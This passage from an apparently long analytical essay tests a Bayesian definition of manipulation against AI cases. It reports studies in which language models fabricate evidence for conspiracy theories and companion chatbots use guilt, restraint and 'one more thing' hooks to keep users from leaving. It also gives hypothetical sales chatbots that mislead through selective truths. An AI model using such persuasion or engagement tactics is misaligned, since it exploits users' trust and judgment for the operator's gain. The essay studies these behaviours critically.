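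A more modest change is to tell the counterpart only how the speaker selects its evidence. Economics usually assumes something close to this. Kamenica (2019) describes Bayesian persuasion as a theory about people who understand how the information they receive is generated. Such a counterpart would put the probability that the offered product is good at 0.04 when the platform has ten to choose from. It would also discount the one bad sign that the rival dealer's assistant found by searching ten indicators. Of the possible changes to the definition, this one gets the most cases right for the least additional information.

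Its drawback is that it treats ignorance about the speaker as bad reasoning. A user who has never heard of the platform's data makes no mistake in updating, yet the definition would attribute the platform's success to her departure from a standard she could not have met.

Knowing how evidence reaches you is not complete protection, either. The judge in *Bayesian Persuasion* had this knowledge and still convicted innocent defendants. In *Memory Manipulation*, it doesn't always protect the hearer herself. She knows the manipulator has made some memories easier to recall, and she corrects for this. But if she has a great many memories, she can still become almost certain of something false, because she can't tell how many memories supporting the other side she has failed to recall.

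It may be better to require speakers to tell people how they choose what to say. A hearer who ignores this disclosure does depart from Bayesian updating, so the original definition covers a speaker that exploits her mistake. Some AI systems may be unable to comply, since a model that has learned to lead with certain facts can't necessarily explain why.

### A separate rule on withholding

The remaining option is to keep the definition unchanged and add a rule about omission, just as a separate rule deals with lies. The rule, taken mostly from Breakey's conditions, is that a speaker should not deliberately leave out something it knows in order to influence the hearer's belief or choice, if the hearer has no good reason to expect the omission. It drops his requirement that the speaker sincerely believe its thesis, so it covers both Anna and the assistant that steers the saver to the worse fund.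 It also covers the platform, if we count an offer as a recommendation. An assistant does not break the rule by running out of space or by not repeating what the user already knows.

This option usefully separates two faults. A system that exploits base-rate neglect needs different training from one that hides inconvenient facts, and a developer could not tell from a single "manipulation" score which problem the system had.

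The rule does not apply to the prosecutor, who withholds nothing. To prevent his strategy, a developer would also have to require a system to choose its searches and tests for their value to the person it is advising. Publishing the plan in advance would not be enough. Kamenica and Gentzkow say their theory applies to registered drug trials, because a company can choose a persuasive design and then register it. To check whether a system meets the requirement, an evaluator could give it a stake in the answer on some runs but not others, and see whether it searches for evidence in different places.

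Applying the rule on withholding also requires a view of what people expect from the speaker. Breakey gives the example of someone buying a car from a best friend who sells cars. The friend may assume that the ordinary rules of selling apply, while the buyer assumes that friendship overrides them. Breakey thinks rational manipulation is possible when expectations conflict like this. A chatbot on a dealer's website is fairly clearly there to sell cars. A general assistant that has helped someone with her taxes and her children's homework is more like the friend, and she has little reason to suspect that it would leave anything out, even if its developer earns a commission on cars.

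## Judging honest argument that changes minds

A definition of manipulation should at least exclude teaching. Read literally, the Bayesian definition counts correcting a hearer's mistakes as manipulation, even though it permits misleading her with well-chosen truths. This is because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a perfect Bayesian already knows every logical consequence of her beliefs. A proof, a worked calculation or a reminder would teach her nothing, so when one of these changes a real person's mind, it counts as exploiting a departure from Bayesian updating.

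### Lessons that would fail on a perfect Bayesian

Logical omniscience follows from the laws of probability, which give every logical truth a probability of 1 and make a claim at least as probable as anything that entails it. A student who accepts the rules of arithmetic but thinks there is a 0.8 probability that 2,047 is prime has already broken these laws. Her tutor writes down 23 × 89, she does the multiplication, and her probability falls to 0.

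Her Bayesian counterpart is supposed to share her prior, but no perfect Bayesian could have a prior of 0.8 for this claim. If we correct the prior, the counterpart starts at 0 and the lesson doesn't change its belief. If we leave the prior at 0.8, the lesson still doesn't change it, because the equation is true in every possible case and therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1. Either way, the student's entire change of belief is excess shift. With the corrected prior, she and the counterpart finish at the same belief, so a drafter who compares only final beliefs could clear the tutor. But the process version depends on whether the influence would have failed on the counterpart, and it would have, because the counterpart already knows what the lesson teaches.

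The same thing can happen to the car buyer who neglects base rates. Suppose she read the coolant record yesterday, along with figures for how often such entries appear in faulty and sound cars, and raised her probability that the car is faulty from 0.1 to 0.57. Today she tells an AI assistant that she won't buy the car. The assistant asks her to imagine 1,000 cars like it. By her own figures, 100 of them have the fault, and 40 of those have coolant entries. The other 900 are sound, and 90 of those have entries. So 40 of the 130 cars with entries are faulty, which is 4/13, or 0.31. She follows the calculation, sees her mistake and buys the car.

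Under the process version, the assistant has manipulated her. Her prior before the conversation was 0.57, the assistant told her nothing new about the car, and a counterpart that started at 0.57 would have stayed there and walked away. The exploitation clause, which exempted the honest warning about coolant, doesn't exempt this calculation, because the assistant chose it in response to her neglect of base rates, just as any good teacher chooses a lesson because of what the student gets wrong. Had the assistant given her the coolant figures and the calculation in a single conversation, her prior would have been 0.1, the counterpart would have reached 0.31 too, and the same lesson would not have counted as manipulation.

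A more capable hearer could not escape the problem either. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on reasoners that are part of the world they reason about, points out that any beliefs a computer could hold about logic must leave something out, because no memory can store all the consequences of a set of beliefs.

### A counterpart that can learn logic

Philosophers of science encountered a version of this problem. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for it. Physicists took his result as strong support for the theory. A perfect Bayesian would have seen what the theory implied as soon as she understood it, so the derivation could not have raised her confidence.

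Ian Hacking in 1967 and Daniel Garber in 1983 responded by describing Bayesians who can learn logical facts. Hacking counted a claim as possible for someone until she knows it is false, even if the claim contradicts itself. Garber treated a statement such as "this theory implies that orbit" as a simple claim with its own probability, which rises to 1 when someone shows the Bayesian the derivation.

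A counterpart of this kind can have the student's prior of 0.8. Suppose the tutor promises to try every possible factor of 2,047 and show her the result. By her own figures, there is a 0.2 chance that she will see a factor and her credence will drop to 0, and a 0.8 chance that the search will fail and it will rise to 1. Her expected credence is still 0.8, so the martingale property holds for logical discoveries as well. When the tutor produces 23 × 89, the counterpart's credence drops to 0 along with the student's, so the lesson is not manipulative.

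A drafter could apply this with a step-checking counterpart. It draws no conclusion that the hearer hasn't drawn, but it checks without error any step of reasoning that a speaker shows it. The car buyer's counterpart would start at 0.57, follow the count of 1,000 cars and arrive at 0.31 with her. Suppose a different assistant told her that, because 40% of faulty cars and 10% of sound ones have coolant entries, the chance of a fault is 40 in 50, or 0.8. The counterpart would notice that this treats faulty and sound cars as equally common, and would stay at 0.57. If the buyer believed the assistant, her excess shift would be 0.23.

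This repair requires someone to decide how much the counterpart works out for itself. It is omniscient again if it works out everything, but if it works out nothing, it will believe two plainly conflicting statements until somebody points out the conflict. A speaker can also lead the counterpart to a one-sided view using only valid steps, by choosing which consequences to point out, much as it can by choosing which facts to mention.

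Hacking and Garber also leave open how confident someone should be before she sees a proof. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, note that mathematicians are often unsure of a conjecture even when they have a good deal of evidence for it. Their answer is logical induction, set out in full in *Logical Induction* (2016), which treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) compares it to a prediction market in which a bet on a mathematical sentence pays off when a theorem prover proves it. A reasoner meets the standard for logical induction if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices while risking only a limited amount.

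Logical induction gives a principled account of reasonable uncertainty about mathematics, but an evaluator could hardly use it. Its guarantees apply in the long run and allow any finite number of unreasonable probabilities, so they don't determine what a student should believe after a ten-minute lesson.

### Judging a lesson by its result

The outcome version, which compares the hearer's belief with what it would have been had the speaker said nothing, handles both lessons without changing the counterpart's logic. The calculation moves the car buyer's belief from 0.57 to 0.31, the figure a perfect Bayesian would have reached yesterday. The student's belief moves from 0.8 to 0, which is correct. We have to measure the distance in probability. In log-odds, 0 is infinitely far from every other probability, so a lesson that took the student from 0.8 to 0.01 would count as no progress.

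But the outcome version also allows bad arguments for correct conclusions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people reasoning questions and had an adviser argue for one of the answers. In one conversation, a human adviser used mistaken reasoning to persuade the participant of the correct answer. A step-checking counterpart would have rejected that argument. Under the exploitation clause, the mistake would be excused if the adviser believed the argument, but someone who knowingly used a bad proof because the hearer couldn't follow it would still count as manipulative.

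An evaluator who uses the outcome version must also know the right answer already. Nobody knows the answer to an unsolved problem in mathematics, but a competent reader can still check a proposed proof line by line. The step-checking version therefore seems the better fix for teaching, and its main drawback is the arbitrary limit on unaided reasoning.

### Valid arguments from the hearer's false beliefs

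A valid argument can still lead someone from a false premise to a false conclusion. Suppose a man is 0.95 sure that no natural product damages the liver. He knows that a certain herb is natural, but he has never put the two beliefs together, and he puts the probability that the herb is safe for his liver at only 0.6. A chatbot that sells supplements knows the herb is dangerous, but correctly points out that his beliefs imply it is safe. He raises his probability to 0.95 and buys the herb.

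None of the repairs counts this as manipulation. The step-checking counterpart finds the inference valid and accepts the conclusion. Logical induction doesn't help, because the mistake is about livers, not logic. The outcome version doesn't count it as manipulation either, since anyone who is 0.95 sure of the premise must be at least 0.95 sure of what follows from it. Tarsney's definition would count it, because the man would reject the premise under semi-ideal conditions.

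Under the laws of probability, the man can't consistently assign 0.95 to the general rule and 0.6 to the herb. He could accept the conclusion, but he could also keep his doubts about the herb and lower his confidence in the rule to 0.6 or less. Bayes' rule doesn't determine which belief he should change, so an evaluator who constructs a counterpart for him has to decide which of his beliefs to keep.

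For the same reason, a definition shouldn't forbid speakers to argue from premises they know to be false. A doctor might use the same argument to show the man where his rule leads, then mention that the herb has put people in hospital, to get him to abandon the rule. Unlike the doctor, the chatbot leaves the man with a belief it knows to be false, but the separate rule on withholding covers that.

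### Fallacies that are good evidence

Most arguments that people hear from chatbots offer evidence rather than proof, and the Bayesian approach handles evidence much better. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, measure the force of an argument by how much it should change someone's belief, and suggest the likelihood ratio as one measure of this. They distinguish this force from how convinced the hearer ends up, which also depends on her prior. Two people with different priors can therefore agree about which argument is stronger, and an evaluator can score an argument without knowing what the hearer believed beforehand.

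Hahn and Oaksford developed the theory to explain the fallacies found in logic textbooks. In *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007), they present these as forms of argument that can be strong or weak depending on their content. One is the argument from ignorance, in which someone infers that something is so because nobody has shown otherwise. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a terrible argument, but "This drug is not toxic, because nobody has observed toxic effects" can be a good one, even though its form is similar.

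Suppose a hearer thinks a drug has a 50% chance of being toxic. A good trial detects 90% of toxic drugs and gives a false alarm for 5% of harmless ones. A weak trial, with a dozen volunteers and a week of observation, has the same false alarm rate but detects only 10% of toxic drugs.

| What she learns | Probability if toxic | Probability if harmless | Likelihood ratio | Her posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
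| Good trial, toxic effects | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 for toxic | 0.95 toxic |
| Good trial, no toxic effects | 0.10 | 0.95 | 9.5 for harmless | 0.90 harmless |
| Weak trial, no toxic effects | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.06 for harmless | 0.51 harmless |

The positive result is the strongest evidence, which Hahn and Oaksford say is typical of clinical tests. Finding no toxic effects is also strong evidence in a good trial, but it is nearly worthless in the weak one. The argument about ghosts fails for the same reason, because nobody has a test that would be likely to detect them or rule them out.

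An evaluator who used a checklist of fallacies to detect manipulation would therefore penalise a chatbot for citing a well-run trial. A better test is whether the hearer's belief moved further than the evidence warranted. If she moves to 0.90 because of the weak trial, 0.39 of that is excess shift.

Some critics object that people can rarely put exact numbers on their premises. Hahn and Oaksford reply that we can vary the numbers and see whether the conclusion changes. If the good trial would catch between 80% and 99% of toxic drugs, a hearer who learns that it found no toxic effects should put the probability that the drug is safe between 0.83 and 0.99. An evaluator who isn't sure of the trial's exact detection rate can still say that 0.90 is reasonable.

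However, the theory inherits the problem of omniscience. Hahn and Oaksford explain that "God exists, because God exists" is valid but a poor argument, because it changes nobody's belief. They also hold that a rational person is committed to the consequences of her beliefs, even those she has never thought of. By that standard, the proof of a difficult theorem should change nobody's belief either, so it has no more force than the argument about God. A drafter can use likelihood ratios to score evidence, but needs something like the step-checking counterpart to score reasoning.

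### Does AI argument favour truth?

Good methods of argument tend to work better for true claims than for false ones. The tutor can show the student two factors of 2,047 because they exist, but could not do the same for 2,053, which is prime. We can say that a method favours truth to the extent that it moves people further towards true claims than towards false ones. Researchers can measure this by having the same speaker argue a randomly chosen side, without needing to know what a perfect Bayesian would have believed.

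*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments of this kind with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75. Participants then talked to a model instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. Some conspiracy theories are true, but most of the ones participants named were poorly supported, so arguing against them is roughly equivalent to arguing for the truth.

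The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Arguing against a theory lowered belief by an average of 12.1 points, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.7. The difference was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, ordinary GPT-4o lowered belief by 12.9 points and raised it by 11.9. The largest changes of mind were more often toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points toward disbelief, while 8% of those who heard arguments for it moved that far toward belief.

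The instructions in both experiments allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It was as effective as before when arguing against conspiracy theories, but its effect when arguing for them fell by about two-thirds. Part of this drop came from the conversations, about 15% of the total, in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed. In many of these it presented accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the effect that ordinary GPT-4o had.

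A model can evidently mislead people a lot with true statements. In all three experiments, most of what the model told people in support of conspiracy theories was accurate. Even in the most accurate quarter of those conversations, belief in the theories rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points respectively.

The fourth experiment compared newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. When told to argue for conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. About 41% of Claude's supporting claims were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's, so the most persuasive of the three also had the lowest share of false claims. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build a model whose arguments favour truth, although only one of these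 four developers had done so.

Participants' willingness to post publicly favoured truth much more than their beliefs did. After hearing arguments against a theory, the share of participants who said they would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for a theory, that share rose by less than 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant. These conversations would therefore be less worrying under a definition of manipulation based on actions than under one based on beliefs.

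### The amount of information and its accuracy

Models seem to persuade people largely by giving them many facts, or apparent facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, 2025) had 19 models argue with people in the UK about 707 political issues, using randomly assigned strategies. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, the most of any of the eight strategies, while moral reframing, which ties an issue to the hearer's own values, did worse than the plain instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) finds the same pattern among human persuaders, and reports that the number of claims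 could account for much of AI's advantage over them.

Hackenburg and colleagues also fact-checked 466,769 claims and found that accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When one version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. The number of false claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

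These results suggest that people respond to the quantity of information and hardly at all to whether it is true. Costello and colleagues call the process "truth-blind" from the receiver's side, because people can't check the claims as they talk. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Few people can inspect reasons as fast as they came in the first three conspiracy experiments, where the researchers checked about 35 claims per participant and the median conversation lasted less than six minutes.

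### Why equal persuasion is not proof of a departure

The same method might have moved a perfect Bayesian equally well towards truth and falsehood, so its equal success with these hearers does not show that they updated badly. Suppose she gives the theory a probability of 0.50 and thinks that a chatbot argues for the correct side 63% of the time. If it argues for the theory, she should move to 0.63, and if it argues against, to 0.37. These shifts of 13 points are about the size that Costello and colleagues found with GPT-4o. The researchers had assigned the sides at random, but a Bayesian with only a participant's information would not know that. The consent form warned participants that some information might be inaccurate, which should have reduced their trust somewhat, though nobody can say exactly how much.

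The results of Jones and colleagues fit this reading fairly well. Their questions had known answers and covered physics, probability, logic and general facts. When participants learned after each conversation whether their answer was right, a model that had given only correct advice persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had given only wrong advice persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. People who adjust their trust as they learn how reliable a source has been are doing roughly what Bayes' rule requires, but they have little basis for adjusting it without feedback.

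Other results in the same study look more like bad reasoning. True answers had an advantage only when participants were already very confident, even though some of the questions were about logic and probability, where a listener could in principle check each step. Flattery was also the tactic that correlated most strongly with success, though a compliment is not evidence for an answer to a physics question. But this correlation doesn't show that flattery caused the success, and someone who can't follow an argument may reasonably trust the adviser instead.

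A method that favours truth can still be manipulative. A system might frighten people only about real dangers, moving them towards the truth by exploiting their tendency to overreact. On many political questions, neither side is simply true, so we can't judge a method by whether it favours the truth.

Persuading people equally well of true and false claims is still a serious warning sign, because it means that the argument itself does nothing to make them more accurate. Suppose a thousand people start with 0.50 credence in various claims, half of them true, and a chatbot moves each person 13 points towards a side chosen by coin toss. Their average squared error rises from 0.25 to about 0.27. If the chatbot instead argues for the correct side 63% of the time, the error falls to about 0.23. Whether people become more accurate therefore depends on how well someone chose the side, and they can't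 tell from the arguments when that choice is wrong.

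## Judging emotional appeals

An emotional appeal can work without giving the hearer an argument to check or a claim to believe. A photograph can get someone to stop smoking, and a plea not to leave can keep a user talking, even if neither person's probabilities change. An emotional appeal can supply evidence, distort how the hearer weighs evidence, or change what she wants. Whether the Bayesian definition can be used to judge the appeal depends on which of these it does.

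### Evidence, distortion and desire

Other people's emotions are often good evidence. Suppose a tenant thinks there is a 0.05 probability that her balcony is unsafe. A structural engineer steps onto it, looks alarmed and steps straight back. If engineers react like this to 60% of unsafe balconies and 3% of sound ones, the likelihood ratio is 20, and the tenant's probability should rise to 0.51. Fear may keep her off the balcony, but a Bayesian in her place would stay off it too. A vivid story can also be evidence if it is typical. The story of a patient picked at random from a clinic's records is some guide to how patients there usually fare, but the story of the clinic's worst case in ten years is almost no guide. Similarly, a chatbot's alarm is evidence of danger only if the chatbot sounds alarmed more often when there is danger than when there isn't.

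The motorway story influenced the cautious car buyer by distorting her judgment, although the fear it caused happened to cancel another bias. More often, fear would push someone's belief past the Bayesian posterior.

The definition fails to cover appeals to desire, because Bayes' rule governs only beliefs. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire". He compared its target to a man assailed by demons that give him a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. The man may have no false beliefs about orange squash. Philosophers have disagreed about how often advertising creates desires in this way, but even when it does, it isn't manipulation under the Bayesian definition.

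One conversation can combine these effects. Suppose a smoker assigns a probability of 0.2 to having early lung disease. An AI health assistant explains that 80% of smokers with the disease get the same breathing test result as he did, compared with 20% of smokers without it. The likelihood ratio is 4, so he correctly raises his probability to 0.5. The assistant then shows him a photograph of a typical late-stage patient, who needs an oxygen tank to cross a room. His probability stays at 0.5, but he decides to quit, which he would not have done on the test result alone.

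### Holding preferences fixed

The definition could cover the photograph if the counterpart did more than update perfectly. It would also keep the hearer's preferences from before the conversation and choose the option with the highest expected utility (the sum of its possible outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability). Influence would then be manipulative if the counterpart would have chosen differently from the hearer.

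Suppose quitting puts the smoker through 6 units of effort and misery and, if he has the disease, spares him 10 units of harm. Leaving aside its other benefits, quitting is worthwhile only if his probability of having the disease is above 0.6, so at 0.5 he goes on smoking. After seeing the photograph, he treats the harm as 15 units, so his threshold falls to 0.4 and he quits. A counterpart that still put the harm at 10 would go on smoking, so the photograph counts as manipulation.

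But that depends on why 10 became 15. Perhaps he knew that the disease kills people but had never considered what it is like to live with it. The photograph then corrected his belief about how bad the disease would be for him, and the counterpart would learn the same thing and also quit. Or perhaps he knew all this and the photograph made him care more. He behaves the same way in both cases, and he may not know which is true. Even in the second case the verdict seems too harsh, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative even when they add no information.

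Holding preferences fixed also makes much ordinary moral influence count as manipulation. If a friend gets a manager who bullies his staff to care about how he treats them, a counterpart with the manager's old preferences would keep bullying them, so the definition would count the friend as a manipulator.

In other cases the extension is too lenient. Suppose a user wants to log off and sleep, which is worth 10 to her, while another half hour with her AI companion is worth 6. The companion begs her to stay, and the guilt she would now feel if she left reduces the value of leaving from 10 to 5. A counterpart that takes the guilt into account will therefore stay, so the plea passes the test. A drafter could tell the counterpart to ignore feelings that the message produced. But then the counterpart would also ignore grief caused by bad news, even though that grief is a good reason to cancel a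 party.

### Which changes of desire are legitimate

A drafter could instead allow influence that changes preferences and forbid only the wrong kinds of change. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way" a person forms preferences or adopts goals. To apply Raz's description, an evaluator needs to know how people form preferences without such interference, and no formula like Bayes' rule exists for that.

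Anthropic applies reflective endorsement to people's desire to keep using an AI product, which matters a great deal to AI companies. In its constitution for the Claude models, it says that acceptable reliance is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn to write it, but probably not if she has said she wants to improve her programming. Anthropic also asks Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people go back to because the friend is good for them and not out of compulsion.

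The difficulty is deciding when the reflection should happen. A woman about to download a companion app might be appalled at the idea of coming to prefer it to her friends. Six months later, she may prefer it and endorse that preference. If the evaluator asks her then, she will always approve of an influence that has changed her thoroughly enough. Asking her beforehand gives a veto to someone who hasn't had the experience, and many people who now love opera or long-distance running would once have refused to become like that. Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions would give both selves all the relevant information, but they might still disagree because they want different things.

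### Emotions that fit

Noggle's trickery account avoids part of this problem because its test is whether an emotion suits the situation, or is what philosophers call "fitting". Fear is fitting when the danger is real, and guilt is fitting when one has done wrong and the guilt is proportionate to how serious the wrong was.

Suppose a man borrowed $2,000 from his sister and never repaid it. She has now asked for it because she can't pay her rent, and he tells an AI assistant to draft an excuse. The assistant says it can, but reminds him that she lent him the money when he had nobody else to ask. He already knew that, but he feels guilty and repays her. None of his probabilities changed, so his excess shift is zero. It is also zero for a user who feels guilty about saying goodnight to a companion chatbot that she knows is only a program, so the Bayesian definition doesn't distinguish the two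 cases. By Noggle's standard, the brother's guilt is fitting and the user's isn't, so only the chatbot is manipulative.

However, fittingness has no equivalent of the likelihood ratio, so nobody can calculate how guilty the brother should feel. Some defenders of this approach hold that a manipulator tries to produce a state that the manipulator considers faulty, while others, including Jason Hanna, hold that the state must actually be faulty. The second view is easier to apply to an AI system, which may not consider anything faulty, but it requires the developer to take sides on moral questions. For example, the developer would have to decide how much pigs' suffering matters to judge whether harrowing stories about pigs manipulate people.

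Askell and colleagues set a similar test in *Claude's Constitution*, which allows Claude to appeal to emotions or self-interest only "in ways that are accurate and relevant". They don't define either word, but an accurate appeal is presumably one that produces a fitting emotion. Relevance is a useful addition. If a man has just lost his mother, his grief is fitting, but a sales assistant that brings her up to sell him a more expensive phone is still manipulating him. Noggle's norm for attention can support the same conclusion, since the man is dwelling on something that has little to do with phones.

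The constitution is stricter about influencing beliefs than about influencing actions. Claude may truthfully tell someone that a job pays well, which is a reason to take it, but may not appeal to self-interest, such as by offering a bribe, to convince anyone that something is true. This agrees with Bayes' rule, because a reward for believing a claim is not evidence for it.

An example in the constitution's discussion of honesty shows how the test might apply to comfort. A pet has died of a preventable illness that nobody caught in time, and its owner asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude could point out that hindsight gives a clarity the owner didn't have then, and that the grief reflects how much they cared, but it shouldn't necessarily say that nothing could have been done. If the early signs were easy to miss, heavy guilt would be unfitting, and relieving it would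 be kind and accurate. If the owner ignored obvious symptoms for weeks, some guilt would fit, and removing all of it would be inaccurate. A Bayesian evaluator could check only what the owner now believes about the illness, not whether their guilt fits.

### A procedure and two pairs of cases

An evaluator could combine these standards in four steps:

1. Check the message for falsehoods and deliberate omissions, and judge those under the separate rules on deception and withholding.
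2. Compare the hearer's beliefs with her counterpart's. If there is a substantial excess shift, and the speaker chose the message because of it or training led the speaker to do so, the appeal is manipulative.
3. Ask whether someone with the hearer's new beliefs and her old preferences would have made the same choice. If so, stop.
4. If not, ask whether the emotion that made the difference fits the facts, in kind and in strength, and bears on the choice. If it doesn't, and the speaker chose the message for that effect or training led it to, the appeal is manipulative.

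The Bayesian definition supplies only the second step. The smoker's case passes that step because his estimate of his risk of serious disease rose from 0.2 to 0.5, as did his counterpart's. He would not have quit with his old preferences, so the evaluator goes on to the last step. The appeal is acceptable because fear seems a fitting response to an even chance of a serious disease and bears directly on whether to smoke.

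Now suppose a shopper is looking at a sofa online and thinks there is a 0.2 probability that its price will go up tonight. She will buy it now if that probability exceeds 0.4. A countdown timer appears, giving her ten minutes. The timer is false, so the shop has already broken the rule on deception. To see whether it has also manipulated her, suppose she knows from experience that shops show such timers before 90% of price rises and 60% of the time when no rise is coming. The likelihood ratio is 1.5:

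1/4 × 1.5 = 3/8

Her counterpart therefore reaches a probability of 3/11, or 0.27, and waits. But the ticking clock flusters her, and her probability jumps to 0.5.

| | Before | After | Counterpart | Excess shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Shopper | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

Both people moved by the same amount, but about three quarters of the shopper's change was excess. If the shop uses the timer because it flusters people, the timer is manipulative. A more trusting shopper might think that shops show timers only 5% of the time when no rise is coming. Her likelihood ratio would be 18, and her counterpart would reach 0.82 and buy the sofa. The timer would then deceive her without exploiting any departure from Bayesian updating, and only the first step detects the deception.

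In the other pair, neither the brother nor the user saying goodnight believes anything new, so both cases reach the last step. The brother's guilt fits and is relevant to whether he should pay. The user, however, has done nothing wrong by going to bed. If chatbots could be lonely, some sympathy might be appropriate, but guilt still would not be.

These steps require information about the hearer, and a transcript may not contain enough of it. The same photograph could inform one smoker, panic another and change the priorities of a third. Even naming the tactic in a message is hard. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, two of the researchers independently labelled the manipulative tactics in 100 chatbot replies and agreed only moderately. A language model given the same job hardly agreed with them at all.

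### Companions that object to goodbyes

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, and many earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when users try to leave. They first found that between 12% and 23% of conversations in three sets of real chatbot conversations included a farewell, so an app can often detect that a user is about to leave.

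GPT-4o then played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and saying goodbye, 200 times on each of six popular apps. On five of them, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye contained at least one of six manipulative tactics, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, never used any.

To measure the effect of these tactics, the researchers had 1,161 people talk for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4. Each person then said goodbye and received either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, assigned at random. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. The table gives the averages and classifies each tactic by how it probably works.

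| Reply to the farewell | Later messages | Seconds stayed | How it probably works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | – |
| Fear of missing out: there is "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | Evidence, distortion or desire |
| Restraint: Jessie grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | Desire (to object) |
| Pressure to respond: Jessie is still waiting for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | Desire (to be polite) |
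| Premature exit: they were just getting to know each other | 0.98 | 43 | Desire (to be polite) |
| Emotional neglect: Jessie exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 42 | Distortion or desire |

The sixth tactic, carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye, was rare, and the experiment left it out. It probably relies on politeness too.

The promise of one more thing is the hardest appeal to classify. It is some evidence that Jessie has something worth hearing. If a companion says this to everyone who tries to leave, the evidence is weak, and a user who expects something important has overreacted to it. But she might expect nothing much and still hate not knowing. De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how curious they felt but not what they expected to hear, so nobody can calculate the excess shift in their beliefs. The plea that Jessie needs the user works by distortion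 if the user believes it just because the program says so, when it would say so whether or not it was true. If she doesn't believe it and feels bad regardless, it works on desire. Nobody can have believed that Jessie was holding their arm, so that appeal can't have worked by convincing users it was true.

The tactics that sound like guilt trips did not seem to work through guilt. Participants rated their feelings afterwards, and guilt accounted for none of the effects. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages under all five tactics, and curiosity accounted for much of the response to the promise of one more thing. Enjoyment explained none of the effects, which weakens the case that people stayed because they were having a good time. These ratings are only weak evidence about causes. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes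 of conversation as after fifteen. Guilt may matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

It is also unclear how much of this counts as successful influence. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied, and in about three quarters the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were just being polite. The plea about needing the user gained Jessie about 26 seconds. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of emotion from that of an open question, because the plain goodbye closed the conversation while most of the other replies invited an answer. An unemotional question, such as what the user was having for dinner, might have kept some people too.

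The most effective tactic, the promise of one more thing, was also the one that made people least likely to say they would quit. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating out of 100 was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after the grabbed arm, 70 after the plea of need and 43 after the promise. People still rated the promise as more manipulative than the neutral reply. Recognising the manipulation may offer some protection, since a later summary of the research in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that people who perceive a manipulative intention respond less to curiosity.

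The audit doesn't show why the apps reply as they do, so it can't settle whether the exploitation clause applies. A company may have trained or instructed its model to keep people talking, or the model may be imitating clingy characters from fiction. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random. Some of these may have been possessive by design, and users who choose such characters may want some jealousy.

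A developer could also deal with goodbyes directly. Researchers quoted in 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots* recommend that companies avoid simulated distress and guilt-inducing language as default responses when users try to end a conversation. Companies could follow this advice without measuring beliefs or deciding which desires are legitimate, and because it applies only to defaults, it would still allow the vampire. But it would not cover the promise of one more thing, which kept people talking longest.

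## Judging framing and suggested interpretations

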